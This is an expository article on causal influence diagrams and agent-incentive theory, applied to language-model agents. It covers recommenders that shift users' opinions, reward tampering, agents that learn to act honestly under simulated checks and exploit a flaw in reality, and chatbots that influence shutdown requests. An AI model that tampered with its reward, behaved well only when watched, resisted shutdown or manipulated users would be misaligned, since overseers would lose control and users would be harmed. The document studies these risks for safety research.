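# Causal influence diagrams and incentive theory applied to language-model agents

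## Causal graphs, decisions and language-model agents

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It has a node for each relevant fact about the world, each choice an agent makes, and each quantity that measures the agent's success. Its arrows show what affects what, and what the agent can observe before it chooses. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s, mainly to help people make better decisions. In 2019 researchers linked to DeepMind began to use a causal version for another purpose. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes that purpose as understanding and predicting the behaviour of machine-learning systems that train on an objective. For example, if a diagram shows that a recommender system could earn more clicks by shifting its users' opinions, its designers have a reason to worry before they train it.

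Much of this work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls that the research direction began with conversations in 2019 about the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The group aims to use causal models to understand agents and their incentives, and so to design safe and fair algorithms. Its members also hope for a general theory of agency. One question for such a theory, according to *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, is when a large language model becomes agentic.

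### Seeing and setting

Consider three variables: whether it rains (R), whether a lawn sprinkler runs (S) and whether the grass turns green (G). A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here rain and the sprinkler both have arrows into the grass, and rain also has an arrow into the sprinkler, because the sprinkler's owner looks at the weather first. The arrows may not form a loop, which makes this a directed acyclic graph. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable also has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each of its values once the values of its parents are fixed, and the product of the mechanisms is the probability of any complete outcome:

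P(r, s, g) = P(r) × P(s | r) × P(g | r, s)

*Causality: a brief introduction*, the working group's primer by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives a version of this example in which the chance of rain is 30%. The sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if and only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is off, it must be raining, so the grass will be green and P(G = green | S = off) = 1. If the passer-by instead switches the sprinkler off, this has no effect on the weather. The chance of rain is still 30%, and without rain the grass gets no water, so P(G = green | do(S = off)) = 0.3.

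The do-notation is Pearl's, and it marks an intervention: a change imposed from outside on how a variable gets its value. To work out the effect, one deletes the arrows into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves every other mechanism alone. For the sprinkler this gives

P(r, g | do(S = off)) = P(r) × P(g | r, S = off)

where the factor P(s | r) has dropped out, since the weather no longer has a say in whether the sprinkler runs. A "soft" intervention is less drastic and replaces the mechanism with a different one, for example a timer in place of the attentive owner. This matters later because researchers in this field model a distributional shift, meaning a change in the environment between training and use, as an intervention of one kind or the other.

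Seeing a variable's value and setting it can support different conclusions about a second variable, even when the first has no influence on the second. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is good evidence about the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change that pressure. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which a common cause U sets both X and Y to its own value and there is no arrow between X and Y. Seeing X = 1 then makes Y = 1 certain, whereas setting X = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p, the probability that U = 1.

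Observational data alone is generally not enough to identify the right graph. Carey's thesis gives an example with a sprinkler and a patch of grass. The sprinkler works and the grass is healthy with probability 0.45, neither is true with probability 0.45, and each is true without the other with probability 0.05. An arrow from sprinkler to grass fits these probabilities, and so does an arrow from grass to sprinkler. The two graphs differ only in their predictions about interventions. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler works from 50% to 90%, but, as Carey notes, transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves it at 50%. Only the graph with the arrow from sprinkler to grass gives that answer. A graph whose mechanisms also give the right answers about interventions is a causal Bayesian network.

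A graph also shows, without any numbers, when learning one variable gives no further information about another, given the variables already known. This holds when the two are d-separated, meaning that every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a path if it sits in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or at a fork (A ← B → C). Where two arrows meet head to head (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B, or something downstream of B, is known. For example, if a timer rather than the weather controls the sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but someone who sees green grass and then learns that the sprinkler was off can infer that it rained.

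If every path between two variables is blocked, the known variables d-separate them, and the two are independent given what is known. *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2020) restates this standard result. An open path allows the two to be dependent but doesn't guarantee it, because the probabilities in the model may happen to cancel out.

A graph with probabilities is not enough to answer some "what if" questions, or counterfactuals. Suppose the sprinkler was on and the grass turned green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? Answering this requires a structural causal model, which puts all chance into background variables and makes every other variable a fixed function of its parents and its background variable. In the primer's example, rain is the background variable and the rest follows from it. The calculation has three steps.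 The first is to update the background on what happened. The sprinkler was on, so the day was dry, and the chance of rain falls from 30% to zero. The second is to switch the sprinkler off in the model, and the third is to compute the result, which is that the grass would certainly not have been green. The plain intervention gave 30% because nothing was known about the day, whereas the counterfactual is about a particular day that was dry.

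Answering counterfactual questions takes more knowledge than predicting the results of experiments, since two models can give the same predictions for every possible experiment and still give different counterfactual answers. Carey illustrates this with two lawns, whose numbers are adjusted slightly here so that the experimental results match exactly. On the first lawn, 90% of the grass thrives only with water and 10% only without it. On the second, 80% thrives only with water, 10% thrives regardless and 10% never does. On either lawn, 90% of the grass is healthy if watered and 10% if left dry. But a healthy patch that was watered would not have thrived without water on the first lawn, while on the second there is a one in nine chance that it would have. No experiment on the lawns can decide between these answers, since nobody can both water a patch and leave it dry. Carey counts this among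 the limitations of incentive theory, whose main definitions involve counterfactuals of this type.

### Adding an agent

A CID is a causal graph with three types of node. Chance nodes (drawn round) are ordinary variables, decision nodes (rectangles) are the agent's choices, and utility nodes (diamonds) are real-valued measures of how well the agent has done. An arrow into a chance or utility node still means causation. An arrow into a decision is an information arrow, which means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. If the owner of the sprinkler decides whether to run it, rain becomes a chance node with an information arrow into the decision, and the greenness of the grass becomes the utility.

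What sets a decision node apart is that it has no mechanism until the agent supplies one. That mechanism is the policy, π: a rule that gives the probability of each decision for each thing the agent might observe. Once the policy is in place the diagram is an ordinary causal Bayesian network, and one can compute the expected utility EU(π), the average of the utility weighted by the probability of each outcome. An optimal policy is one that makes EU(π) as large as possible. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define regret as the shortfall from that maximum:

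regret(π) = max EU − EU(π)

If green grass is worth 1 and anything else 0, running the sprinkler only on dry days achieves the maximum expected utility of 1. Never running it achieves 0.3, a regret of 0.7. Running it every day also achieves 1, so an optimal agent can ignore the weather. If each use of the sprinkler subtracts 0.1 from utility because of the water it uses, running it only on dry days yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, and running it every day yields 0.9, a regret of 0.03. The arrows in the graph are the same, but every optimal policy now has to take account of the rain. The incentive concepts of 2019 to 2021 are largely statements about what optimal policies must do, and regret is the measure of competence in the 2024 theorem on what robust agents have to learn.

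One can ask counterfactual questions about an agent by adding background variables and fixed functions to the CID while leaving the decision open. Everitt and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model and credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid. They restrict most of their analysis to a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a long task can count as one decision.

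An ordinary influence diagram, unlike a causal one, supports conclusions only about the effects of the agent's decision, not about the effects of changing anything else. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue that incentives often cannot be inferred without the causal relationships in the environment, because the ways an agent can reach its objective depend on them.

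### Where language models come in

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Developers first train it on a large body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human feedback, usually through a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It may also reflect success at a task, such as writing code that passes its tests.

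The model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools through an ordinary computer program. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web, run code or send a message. The program executes the command and appends the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. The cycle continues until the task is finished or the program stops it.

A CID is easy to draw for a language-model agent. For a model that repairs software, one chance node can represent the faulty code, a decision node the model's edits, a second chance node the edited code, and a utility node the test results. The information arrow represents the model's input, and the model's weights determine its policy. But the diagram describes the problem that the developers set, and the utility node is the score that they used in training. After training there may be no score, and nothing in the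 weights is labelled as a goal. A model with good test results might be aiming at working code, at passing tests, at the approval of whoever reads the output, or at nothing that a single utility function describes well.

Most of the mathematics assumes that these matters are already settled. Richens and Everitt, for example, assume that the utility function is known, although they do not assume that the agent knows the causal graph of its environment. According to Carey, few researchers had used incentive concepts in practical experiments by 2024, probably in part because the concepts require knowledge of the causal graph. Most advanced systems did not work with explicit causal models, and whatever causal knowledge they had was spread over many weights and hard to extract.

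Even the choice of nodes is open to dispute. In the discussion below the primer, a reader objected that somebody has to divide the world into variables, and that an AI system might divide it differently from a human. In the reader's example, a sprinkler's sensor is supposed to respond to a violet cube, but the owner puts out a cube painted in a fine mixture of red and blue. The owner sees violet but the sensor doesn't, so the grass dies. The reply was that causality is indeed relative to the chosen variables, and that the same problem affects any language for describing AI systems. That seems right, but it offers little help to someone choosing variables for a particular language model.

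The group has treated this as a research problem of its own. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes building a causal model of a trained and deployed agent from later using that model to infer the agent's behaviour. For a language-model agent, the first step is the difficult one because the language model comes with no written causal graph or objective. Researchers therefore need to know how far they can recover the graph or the objective from the language model's behaviour or internals, and how much of incentive theory still applies where they cannot.

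## 2019 to 2021: reading an agent's incentives from a diagram

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) formalized two questions that a designer can ask about a CID. Which variables would the agent benefit from observing before it decides, and which would it benefit from controlling? From the answers, the designer can identify which information and which points of influence need protection. For example, an employer may not want a program that screens job applications to use the applicants' ethnicity, and the developers of a reinforcement-learning agent do not want it to take over the mechanism that computes its reward.

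The papers of 2019 to 2021 answer these questions with theorems and worked examples. None of them tests a trained system.

### Observation and intervention incentives

Take the sprinkler owner again, with green grass worth 1 and each use of the sprinkler costing 0.1. An owner who sees the weather can earn 0.93 on average, and one who cannot see it can earn at most 0.9. Decision analysts call the difference, here 0.03, the value of information. In the 2019 paper, an agent has an observation incentive for a variable X when this value is positive:

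max EU (with an arrow X → D) > max EU (without that arrow)

Here D is the decision, and each maximum is over all policies available to the agent. X can be a variable the agent cannot observe, but it cannot be downstream of D, because an arrow from X to D would then create a loop. For example, the owner cannot base today's watering on how green the grass is afterwards.

The paper's example is a machine-learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its utility. The right intake depends on how active the user is. The system cannot measure activity directly, but it sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from that count. Observing activity directly would help, and the step count is a useful proxy for it. The distance estimate adds nothing useful because the step count already contains all the information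 it provides about activity.

Checking for d-separation gives the same answer from the graph alone. An observation incentive for X is possible if and only if an open path links X to a utility node downstream of D, given D and everything else the agent observes. In the fitness example, the step count has such a path, through activity to fitness. The distance estimate does not, because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already observes. Everitt and colleagues call an observation that fails this test nonrequisite. An optimal policy never needs it, so deleting its information arrow from the diagram does not lower the best achievable utility.

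For the question about control, suppose that the owner could also choose the weather. It would then rain every day, the sprinkler would stay off, and the owner would earn 1 instead of 0.93. The gain of 0.07 is the value of control, and an agent has an intervention incentive for X when this value is positive:

max EU (over π and g) > max EU (over π alone)

where g is a soft intervention on X, which the agent may choose as it likes. The graphical test has two steps: delete all nonrequisite information arrows, then look for a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from X to a utility node.

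*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates the reason for the deletion with an example. Mr Jones sees a weather forecast and notices whether his newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to water his lawn. He could benefit from changing the forecast, since a more accurate one would lead to better watering. The newspaper also has a directed path to the grass through his decision, but he has no reason to let it affect his watering. Deleting the arrow from the newspaper to his decision removes that path, and with it any value in controlling the newspaper.

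A graph does not specify probabilities or utilities, so a test on the graph can only show whether an incentive is possible. The test is sound if, whenever a graph fails it, no choice of probabilities and utilities for that graph produces the incentive. It is complete if, whenever a graph passes, at least one choice does. A graph can therefore pass a sound and complete test even when the incentive is absent in a particular case. For example, if water is free, the sprinkler owner can water every day and gains nothing from observing the rain, even though the graph still has an arrow from rain to grass.

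Decision analysts had proved the observation test sound by 2001, and Everitt and colleagues later proved it complete. As Carey explains, completeness does not follow from the standard theorem on d-separation. That theorem guarantees that if a path is open, some choice of probabilities makes the utility depend on X. But if the best decision is the same whatever the value of X, observing X does not help, even when the utility depends on it. The proof therefore has to construct a case in which the agent does worse without observing X.

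### Influence that the agent can exert

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) used two examples to show that the earlier concepts of intervention incentive and observation incentive both overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy. A chess program would gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns on the next move, so by the 2019 definition it has an intervention incentive for the resignation, even if no move on the board could bring it about. Likewise, a pilot has an observation incentive for the aircraft's altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The paper proposed two replacements that take account of what the agent can observe and affect.

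The replacement for the observation incentive is the response incentive. A variable X has one if every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy there must be some value x and some setting ε of the background variables for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

D(ε) is the agent's decision in circumstances ε, and D_x(ε) is its decision in the same circumstances after an outside intervention sets X to x. Suppose water costs money and an intervention makes it rain on a day that would have been dry. An owner following an optimal policy would see the rain and leave the sprinkler off, so rain has a response incentive. If water is free, the incentive disappears, because at least one optimal policy ignores the weather.

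The policy stays fixed during the intervention. For a language-model agent, this corresponds to changing something that affects the model's input after training, without updating the weights.

The graphical criterion again starts by deleting the nonrequisite information arrows. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if the remaining graph has a directed path from X to the decision. The diagram for the pilot with broken sensors has no such path from the altitude. Designers want this path to exist for some variables. For example, an agent should respond to an instruction to shut down, but it may not if the diagram has no path from the instruction to the agent's decision.

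For the intervention incentive, the 2020 paper substituted a control incentive, which the 2021 paper *Agent Incentives* renamed the instrumental control incentive. The definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that runs through X. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that results when X takes that value while the agent's actual decision has all its other effects as usual. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a situation where the agent observes o, if for every optimal policy some alternative decision d gives

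E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

On a dry day the sprinkler owner waters the lawn, the grass turns green, and the utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the grass stayed as it would have been without watering, but the owner still paid for the water, the grass would be brown and the utility would be −0.1. Because the two utilities differ, the owner has an instrumental control incentive on the grass. On a rainy day the owner has no such incentive, since the grass turns green whatever the owner does. There is never an instrumental control incentive on the rain, because the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather.

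*Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the same calculation by splitting the agent's decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. An instrumental control incentive exists if changing the copy that acts through X changes the utility.

The graphical criterion is that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X, so X_d is the same as X, or X cannot change the utility. Both sides of the formula are equal in either case, which proves soundness. If there is a path, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. Holding X at the value it would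 have had under 0 reduces the utility to 0, so there is an incentive on X, which proves completeness.

### The four concepts together

The 2021 paper kept two older concepts from decision analysis, value of information and value of control, under their original names, alongside the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt and colleagues, value of control concerns what the agent wants to control, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns what it both wants to control and can control.

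The example of Mr Jones's lawn shows how the four criteria classify the variables in a single diagram. Mr Jones sees the forecast and the newspaper. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, and the grass also depends on the sprinkler and, we assume, the groundwater. His utility is the greenness of the grass. Each entry in the table records whether the graph allows the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
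|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Forecast | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Groundwater | possible | no | possible | no |
| Newspaper | no | no | no | no |
| Grass | not defined | no | possible | possible |

Mr Jones would benefit from knowing the groundwater level, but nothing he sees depends on it, so his decision cannot respond to it. He would also like to control the weather, but his sprinkler can affect only the grass.

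A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information. In another of the 2021 paper's examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and the program's utility is its accuracy. The example assumes that race affects which school a person attends, that the school affects their education and so their grades, and that gender has no effect on grades. Once the program knows the school, learning an applicant's race would not improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. Race still has a possible response incentive, because it affects the school and using the school can improve the program's predictions. Gender has no response incentive, although the program observes it directly.

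Matt Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had a sensitive attribute of the person, such as race, been different. Carey proves that every optimal policy violates this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. In the university example, the graph therefore shows that every optimal predictor can be unfair with respect to race, but that there is always an optimal predictor that is fair with respect to gender. Withholding the high school from the program removes the response incentive on race but may make the predictions less accurate.

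Researchers disagree about whether every such influence is unfair. Some accept an influence of race that runs entirely through a feature that is reasonable to use. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed testing for an incentive to infer the sensitive attribute instead, and by that test the grade predictor has no unfair incentive with respect to race. Carey and colleagues suggest that the two tests could be combined, so that an attribute raises concern only if it has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. The theory can be used to define the difference between these positions precisely, but not to determine which is right.

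### The content recommender

The best-known example in these papers is an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user and receives utility for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. The diagram therefore has a directed path from posts to influenced opinions to clicks, so the algorithm could have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest that this incentive could arise, for example, because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so an algorithm could get more clicks by making its users more emotional.

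The papers give no numbers for this example, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the algorithm chooses one type of post, neutral or polarising, and shows it in two rounds. The user has their original opinions in the first round. Polarising posts shift those opinions before the second round, while neutral posts leave them unchanged. The table gives the expected clicks in a single round.

| Type of post | User with original opinions | User with shifted opinions |
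|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Neutral posts earn 0.5 now and 0.5 later, a total of 1.0. Polarising posts earn 0.4 now and 0.8 later, a total of 1.2, so the optimal policy is to polarise. To test for an instrumental control incentive, keep the polarising posts but hold the user's opinions where neutral posts would have left them. The second round then also earns 0.4, and the total falls from 1.2 to 0.8. In the notation of the definition,

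E[U(opinions under neutral posts)] = 0.8 ≠ 1.2 = E[U]

and this difference is the instrumental control incentive. It also explains the choice of posts. Without their effect on opinions, polarising posts would earn less than neutral ones, so the algorithm shows them only because they change the user.

By contrast, the value of controlling the user's opinions is zero. The algorithm can already earn 1.2 by shifting those opinions and showing polarising posts, and it could earn no more by setting them directly. A designer who looked only at value of control in this model would miss the problem.

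An agent with an instrumental control incentive on a variable does not always benefit from changing it. Suppose that polarising posts yielded only 0.5 from a user with shifted opinions. Their total would then be 0.9, so the algorithm would choose neutral posts, which total 1.0. If the user's opinions were held where polarising posts would have put them, neutral posts would yield only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Because this differs from 1.0, the incentive is still present, although the best policy now leaves opinions as they are. The definition covers any variable through which the agent's choice affects its utility, whether the agent gains by changing that variable or by preserving it. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the utilities further.

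Carey and colleagues propose changing the objective to remove the incentive. Designers cannot stop the posts from influencing opinions, but they can reward the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks. With the same numbers, both rounds now use the left-hand column of the table. Neutral posts score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and polarising posts score 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the algorithm chooses neutral posts. Setting the user's opinions to any other value leaves the score at 1.0, because the score no longer depends on them. In the diagram, the change removes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility, which breaks the only path that made the incentive possible. Methods for removing incentives in this way later became a separate line of research.

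The change only works if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on long histories of use may have learned that polarising posts lead to more clicks later, and rewarding its predictions would bring the incentive back. The 2020 paper suggests training the model on data in which each user saw only one post. If the objective still rewards a proxy for opinions, meaning a variable that changes along with them, the algorithm may choose the same posts as before, even though it has no incentive to change opinions themselves.

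Removing the incentive may also fail to protect the user. If polarising posts happened to yield 0.6 from a user with original opinions, the agent would choose them under the new objective too, and they would still shift the user's opinions as a side effect. Carey later defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers both influence that helps the agent gain utility and predictable side effects of optimal behaviour.

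A chat assistant trained on users' ratings has a diagram of the same shape. Its replies can change what a user believes or feels, which can in turn affect the rating. The criterion therefore allows for an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind. This is a reason to look for manipulation, but it is not evidence that any particular assistant manipulates its users. Manipulation is also a wider concept, for which later work considered intent as well.

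### Optimal agents, known graphs and single decisions

The graphical criteria give a yes or no answer, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their later account of the theory. A recommender that could gain a tenth of a percent more clicks by shifting opinions has the same diagram as one that could double its clicks that way. In a realistic diagram of a deployed system, where most things affect most others, the criteria will classify many incentives as possible. They are more informative when they rule an incentive out, and the papers mostly use them this way, comparing training set-ups to find one without the unwanted path.

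A finding that an incentive is absent depends on the graph being correct. If the designers overlook the arrow from posts to opinions, the criterion will rule out an incentive that in fact exists. A superfluous causal arrow generally does less harm, since it tends to produce false alarms rather than hide incentives. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to include a causal arrow, although the criteria will then rule out less. There is no similarly safe default for information arrows, because adding one can hide an incentive. If a diagram wrongly shows Mr Jones observing the weather itself, the forecast appears to add nothing, and the criteria rule out value of information and a response incentive for a forecast he in fact relies on. Working from correlations alone does not avoid the problem. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt that inferring incentives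 is impossible without causal assumptions. When the working group wrote *Incentives from a causal perspective*, it was still an open question which types of incentive this strictly holds for.

The definitions also assume optimal behaviour. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that requires no knowledge of how an agent works inside but assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. A trained system may not behave optimally. It may never discover that polarising posts increase its reward in the long run, in which case the incentive exists but has no effect. Or it may respond to a variable that no optimal policy would need, because that variable was a useful guide in training. For a language model, the second possibility is at least as troubling as the first, and a diagram of the task does not show it.

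The complete results for all four concepts hold for diagrams with one decision, but a language-model agent may make hundreds of choices during a task, each after seeing the results of earlier ones. If the whole policy is treated as a single decision, the analysis no longer shows which choice an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to analyse one choice and assume that the policies behind the others stay fixed. That assumption can be wrong, particularly if other agents are involved. For example, an adversary who learns that an agent has better information may become more cautious, so the extra information leaves the agent worse off.

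The single-decision test can mislead when applied to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another, the critic, whose own objective is to predict the reward that will follow. The actor's score comes from the critic and not from the state of the world, so no path runs from its action through the state to its utility. Under the test, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, so in practice the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

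Later work has extended parts of the theory. According to Carey, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues gave a complete criterion in 2022 for which observations matter in multi-decision diagrams that are "soluble". Roughly, these are diagrams whose decisions can be optimised one at a time, including every diagram where the agent remembers all its earlier observations and choices. For diagrams that are not soluble, Carey's 2024 thesis makes progress towards a complete criterion but does not reach one. Causal games extend CIDs to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. PyCID, an open-source Python library by members of the working group, computes optimal policies and checks the graphical criteria once the user supplies the graph.

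## 2019 to 2025: changing the training set-up to remove an incentive

If a diagram shows a path that gives an agent an unwanted incentive, the agent's designers can try to cut the path by changing what they reward. For example, they could reward a recommender for the clicks that its users' original opinions would have produced, instead of for actual clicks. Researchers developed several other methods between 2019 and 2025. Most of the evidence for these methods consists of proofs and experiments in small simulated environments, but in 2025 a team at Google DeepMind also trained language models with one of them.

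### Reward tampering

A reinforcement-learning agent's reward usually comes from a computer program, the implemented reward function, which takes in data about the environment and returns a number. Users may be able to update this program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when an agent can get more reward by interfering with the process that produces it than by doing its task. The agent might tamper with the reward function itself, by altering the program or the feedback that trains it, or with the function's inputs, for example by covering a camera. Exploiting a badly designed reward function without interfering with it does not count as tampering.

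Let S_t be the state of the environment at time t, and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. The reward is

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

The designers want the agent's first action, A_1, to earn reward by changing the environment, along the path A_1 → S_2 → R_2. If the action can also affect the reward function's settings, Θ_2, there is a second path, A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, and the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on its own reward function. With input tampering, the action affects the reward through the data that the reward function receives.

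In the paper's example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either −1 or +1. The user corrects the settings if the agent passes by, but the agent can also flip each one by standing on a particular square. A standard agent that acts optimally sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

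One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. At time k it maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + ...

Since Θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts, changing later settings does not directly raise this sum. But it can still affect the sum indirectly, because the settings at time 2 determine what the agent will try to achieve at time 2, which affects the state at time 3. An agent that plans with this in mind has a reason to preserve its reward function, even if that function is wrong. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent can instead plan as if it would keep pursuing its current objective whatever happens to the settings. It then has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so the correction goes through and it collects diamonds.

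The proof for this second agent assumes that two arrows are absent from the diagram. The settings must not affect the rest of the environment, and the reward for a state must not depend on which settings are in effect when the agent reaches it. The first condition could fail if other agents can inspect the agent's reward function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

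Another approach, direct learning, lets an agent plan for corrections without trying to steer them. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Its actions can change the evidence but not the intended reward function. Under similar assumptions about missing arrows, the only remaining incentive is to make the feedback more informative. This is often welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get information. Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. A variant avoids this problem by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

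For input tampering, Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that an agent should compute its utility from its model of the environment instead of from raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by covering a camera if its model still represents what is behind the cover. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a designer can combine principles of both types to remove both incentives. Their results concern what optimal agents would do, and they did not train any agents.

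### Overrides and shutdown

A supervisor may override the actions an agent's policy chooses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the choice of learning algorithm affects whether an agent learns to evade such overrides. Q-learning values each action as if the agent could always take the best available action next, even if the supervisor would override it. It therefore converges to the policy that would be best without overrides. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that receive the most reward, do take overrides into account. In one small test, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could either do it honestly (for a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality) or exploit a flaw (for 1 and 3). If it chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the task, for a reward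 of −3, if the policy exploited the flaw in simulation. In all 100 runs, Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning received less reward, but its behaviour made the flaw easy to see. Ignoring overrides can also be a drawback. In another test, the Q-learning agent drank whisky that made its later actions partly random, because it ignored that interference too.

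Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked which conditions guarantee that a human can safely rely on shutting an agent down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking, which might influence whether the user asks it to stop, or carry on regardless. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the agent shuts down, and U the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Obedience means that a request always leads to shutdown:

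P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know (o), continuing would be worse:

if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0

where U_{S=0} is the utility if the agent shuts down. The agent must behave so that the human is certain to be vigilant. Caution means that shutting the agent down would not leave the human below the neutral level:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

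Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, so E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The three earlier algorithms that Carey and Everitt examined meet these conditions only under strong assumptions. Their own algorithm maximises reward subject to all three conditions, and it succeeds whenever some policy can satisfy them. But checking the vigilance and caution conditions requires knowing the human's true utility function, and designers who knew it could train the agent to maximise it directly. One of the earlier algorithms, causal indifference, has the agent prepare for a shutdown request while ignoring its own influence on whether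 the request comes. Causal indifference is a special case of a more general method.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to remove an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" variables. These are variables that are hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, such as a person's political beliefs. The designers of a recommender may not know which beliefs it should encourage, or may think it wrong to encourage any. They can instead train it with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not run through the delicate variable.

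The designers first decide which part of the state is delicate (Z). They then choose a baseline action, ā, for example what a policy they trust would do, and work out Z_ā, the value that Z would have had under the baseline. Finally, they score each possible action a by the utility it would produce if Z took that value while everything else responded to a as usual:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

If the task has several steps, the calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later actions. Subtracting the baseline action's score gives the path-specific effect of a, which is the difference a makes along the paths that avoid Z. The same amount is subtracted from every action's score, so the best action stays the same.

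The earlier recommender example, with its invented click rates, shows how the score works. If the baseline is to show neutral posts, Z_ā is the user's original opinions, and the agent shows neutral posts, as it does when its reward is the predicted clicks. If the designers instead choose polarising posts as the baseline, perhaps because an existing system already shows them, the score holds second-round opinions at their shifted values. Neutral posts then score 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and polarising posts score 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The agent now polarises its users, although it has no incentive to change their opinions. The choice of baseline can therefore matter as much as removing the incentive.

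Choosing the action with the best score is the same as maximising ordinary utility in a modified model where neither the action nor anything it affects has an arrow into Z. That model has no directed path from the action to Z, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z.

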